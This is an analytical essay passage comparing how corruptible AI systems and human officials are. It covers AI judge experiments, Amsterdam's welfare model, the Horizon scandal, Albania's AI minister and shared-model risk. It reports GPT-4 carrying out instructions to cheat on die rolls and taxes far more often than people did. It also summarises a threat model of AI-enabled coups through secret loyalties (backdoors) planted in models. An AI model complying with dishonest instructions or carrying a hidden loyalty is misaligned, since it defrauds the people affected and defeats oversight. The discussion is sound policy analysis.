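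Sympathy made no clear difference to the judges in that case, but it did in another. For *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had already decided. When precedent favored upholding the conviction and the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run. The judges upheld it about 40 percent of the time and the students about 91 percent. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone who read only those reasons would have missed what influenced the decisions. People often make the same complaint about AI.

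Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a court. The judges in the car accident case had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the war crimes judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. The 200 runs of GPT-5 are like one judge answering 200 times, so they are strong evidence of that judge's consistency but don't show how a varied group of AI judges would behave.

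The bigger omission, for a comparison of institutions, is that nobody tried to corrupt anyone. A party to a real case might bribe a human judge. If the judge were a published model, a party could download it and test thousands of versions of a brief on the unmodified copy until one won.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Corruption often requires someone willing to do as they are told. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and machines in that role. Its main task is one that researchers often use to measure cheating. A participant sees the roll of a die, reports the number, and earns more money for reporting a higher number.

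In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about 95 percent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. More than 84 percent cheated when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting it a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Such a vague goal lets people profit from a false report without making it themselves or asking the machine to make it.

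In another part of the study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either other people or language models carried them out. Nearly all of both groups followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people, and the difference in cheating came mostly from the machines complying more often.

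Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often than GPT-4 did, but whoever can change the official copy can weaken this safeguard, as the unauthorized edits to Grok's instructions suggest.

The experiment may overstate how often real officials refuse such orders from a superior, because the stakes were small and the human agents could refuse without losing their jobs. Even so, it counts against the common assumption that a machine is less corruptible because it wants nothing for itself, since the person instructing it may have taken a bribe.

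### Smart Check and Amsterdam's caseworkers

Before introducing its welfare model, Amsterdam tested its own staff for bias, which few governments do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. The first version of the model had the opposite bias and was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch citizenship. Retraining removed that bias, but in the live pilot the model made the same kind of biased errors as the caseworkers.

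Amsterdam's internal tests had suggested that the model was 20 percent better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model was no better than a caseworker and flagged more people for investigation. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

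The comparison is weaker than it looks because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the manual check during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the verdict depends on how caseworkers had performed earlier, with other applicants. According to a page on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot's results were positive on the chosen measures and the project ended because of the city council's concerns.

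Bias is also hard to compare because it has several conflicting definitions. In tests, the first model flagged 43.9 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 25.9 percent of the Dutch ones. Yet among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch. The model was therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between two groups, no realistic model or caseworker can satisfy both measures. A city that wants a system "no worse than the staff" has to say in advance which measure it means.

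When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to the manual process that its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the journalists, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. Chen has a point about consistency, but the model also failed the lower standard applied to human agents, at least on the number of people investigated.

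The council that represents benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing system was discriminatory too, and said the council had always held that view. People in that position wanted higher benefits and less suspicion, which the choice between a biased model and biased staff leaves out.

### The Post Office and Horizon

People and machines failed together in the British Post Office scandal, although comparisons between the two assume that they fail separately. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in its branches. Horizon was an ordinary accounting system with no AI, and it later belonged to the technology company Fujitsu. Its faults made money appear to be missing, and subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 of them were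 convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office itself.

Some of Horizon's faults were simple. In 2015, the screen froze while a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again, and the system entered the delivery four times, which left her £24,000 short on paper.

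Outsiders couldn't read the code. Fujitsu's staff could fix it, and they could also remotely add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. For years the Post Office denied that this was possible. The denial mattered in court, because if nobody else could change the accounts, the subpostmaster was the only suspect. English law also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had no way to get that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted handing it over even when 555 subpostmasters sued.

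The subpostmasters won their case against the Post Office in 2019. The High Court found that the early version of the Horizon accounting software was far from robust and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The judge compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2024, Parliament overturned the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single act. The following year, a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

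Published code would have helped the defendants' experts, but it wouldn't have shown who had logged in. To find that out, the subpostmasters needed something like the append-only logs described earlier, with each branch signing its own entries so that an entry from Fujitsu would stand out. They also needed to know that the same faults were appearing at many branches at once, which is normally the quickest way to tell a software error from a theft. The Post Office kept them from seeing this pattern, and many recall its helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems.

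Supporters of AI can cite the Horizon scandal, in which managers, lawyers and investigators went along with an injustice for well over a decade, though skeptics can answer that those people did so partly because they believed the computer.

### Albania's incorruptible minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in presenting AI as a solution to official corruption. Its AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW.

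The people who run Diella were soon under investigation for rigging tenders. Diella belongs to the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's computer systems. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. The prosecutors accuse officials of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against the agency's tenders.

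By August 2026, courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that nobody had yet been indicted and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. On August 26, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors had sought for months and regard as a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

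The agency's former director has since been released from house arrest. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that in November she was checking in with the police twice a month and couldn't leave the country, and that the investigation was continuing. No court has convicted her or the others.

Diella remains in office. On November 17 the avatar presented a new centralized purchasing system, which the public broadcaster covered in Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The same day, Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

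How much Diella decides is unclear. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence that it was making decisions on its own. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders. The case therefore can't show whether an AI system awards contracts more honestly than officials do. It does show why restricting changes to a list of authorized people works only if those people are trustworthy. If the allegations are true, a tamper-proof Diella would still have been open to the group most likely to rig a tender.

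### A thousand officials or one shared model

Suppose a country has 1,000 procurement officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupt. On average, ten are corrupt. The government then replaces them all with one model, running in 1,000 offices, which also has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted. The average is still ten corrupt offices, but there is now a 99 percent chance that none are corrupt and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

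| | 1,000 independent officials | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrupt offices | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no office is corrupt | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that at least half are corrupt | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

If the country relies on officials, some of them will almost certainly be corrupt, but corruption will almost certainly never be everywhere. If it uses the model instead, there will probably be no corruption, but there is a one in a hundred chance that every office is corrupt on the same day.

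Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of corrupt offices. If ten corrupt offices do ten times the harm of one, the two arrangements do equal harm on average. If harm grows with the square of the number of corrupt offices, because they can be exposed only while some honest offices remain, the shared model does about 91 times as much harm on average. In that case, a model could halve the average amount of corruption and still be the worse choice.

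Copies of a model can share unintended mistakes in the same way. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, GPT-4.1 always applied South Dakota's standard correctly but never applied Wyoming's rule correctly. Its overall score of 50 percent was close to the judges', but if the model decided every case, a Wyoming plaintiff would have no chance of being assigned a different judge who applied the rule correctly.

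The example is unfair to the model in one respect, because real officials are not independent of one another. They share superiors, training and sometimes a criminal network. The Post Office's staff did not make 1,000 independent judgments, and the allegations in Albania concern an agency's leadership. The more closely officials follow one another, the closer their results come to those in the second column.

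### When abuse no longer needs many hands

The chance of corrupting half the offices matters most for the gravest abuses, which need many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for many people's help has long protected societies from their leaders. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has to persuade soldiers, police and civil servants to help, and enough of them may refuse that the attempt fails. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader needs only the systems' obedience.

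AI could enable a takeover in several ways. A head of state could openly deploy AI that is loyal to one person. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, which is a kind of backdoor. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out the takeover.

The die-roll experiment gives a rough idea of what is lost when AI systems replace people. If an improper order has to pass through three people, and each independently complies 42 percent of the time, it gets through about 7 percent of the time. With three AI systems that each independently comply 93 percent of the time, it gets through about 80 percent of the time. If all three are copies of the same model, they may well comply or refuse together, so the second and third add little protection.

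This argument both supports and counts against proposals that let everyone read a model but only a few people change it. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a chance to look for a secret loyalty, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want such audits. But restricting changes to a short list of people creates the small group they worry about. Five people with write access to a shared model can change how it makes all its decisions overnight, which no five people could do to an office of 1,000 officials.

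Abuse by human institutions requires many people to cooperate, but how much protection this ever gave is open to dispute. Plenty of people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew enough to object, yet the prosecutions continued. Officials have also cooperated with far worse abuses. Still, needing people's cooperation slows abuse and leaves more witnesses, which is valuable even when most people comply.

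### The case for having one system to inspect

The best answer to the shared-failure argument is that a single system is much easier to examine than the minds of many officials. An auditor who tests one model tests the system used by all 1,000 offices, and can rerun the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which officials would not accept if they were the ones being tested.

Suppose the government in the example has a fixed budget for inspection. If it spreads the budget over 1,000 officials, it catches each corrupt one with a probability of 10 percent, and the average number of corrupt offices falls from ten to nine. If it spends the budget on the model instead, it catches a corruption before use with a probability of 90 percent. The average then falls to one, and the chance that every office is corrupt falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A model is also quicker to repair.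 Amsterdam could retrain its model and measure the result, whereas it has yet to publish its report on the caseworkers.

The 90 percent figure is the weak point. It is plausible for a score built from 15 features, where an auditor can examine every rule, but optimistic for a large language model, given how often auditors missed behavior that researchers had planted. A repair can also introduce a fault everywhere at once, as Amsterdam's did. And if a system's owner insists that it is infallible, nobody will inspect it.

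Using several models can restore some of the protection that comes from dividing a decision among many people. If three models from separate developers vote on each tender, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400. The risk is higher if the developers trained on the same data or copied one another's models. Having human officials decide a randomly chosen share of the cases would add judges who differ more from the models than the models do from one another, and would allow an ongoing comparison of human and model decisions.

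Keeping human staff would also make the decision to rely on AI easier to reverse. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, point out that a government that gives up its human staff may be unable to go back, even when the system performs badly. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check within months because it still had its caseworkers, an option a country would lose if it dismissed its 1,000 officials.

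### Surveys of trust in AI and in governments

Many people already seem to prefer AI to human institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people in dozens of countries through its Global Dialogues, has found that they tend to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. They put less trust in the companies that make the chatbots. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favor. Support was 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of respondents in Britain were opposed.

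Such results depend as much on how people see governments as on how they see AI. A scandal in parliament can put a chatbot ahead in a survey even if the chatbot hasn't improved. Respondents are also comparing a service that answers questions politely and at once with an authority that collects taxes and refuses applications, and few of them have tried to appeal after an AI system refused them a benefit.

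The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers is also hard to reconcile with how these systems work. Someone who trusts a chatbot but not the company behind it is still relying on that company, which writes the instructions, holds the official copy and decides who may change it.

People's answers also depend on what they are told. In a British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, participants read about either officials or AI handling taxes, welfare benefits or bail. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. When the descriptions mentioned that the decisions might be hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

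A government can use a survey to learn whether people would accept an AI system, and perhaps what would change their minds, but not whether the system makes fewer errors or is harder to corrupt than the officials it would replace, because the respondents don't know. To test whether people's trust depends on the evidence, researchers could show them the measured error rates of a model and of the officials, using some cases where the model has the better record and others where the officials do.
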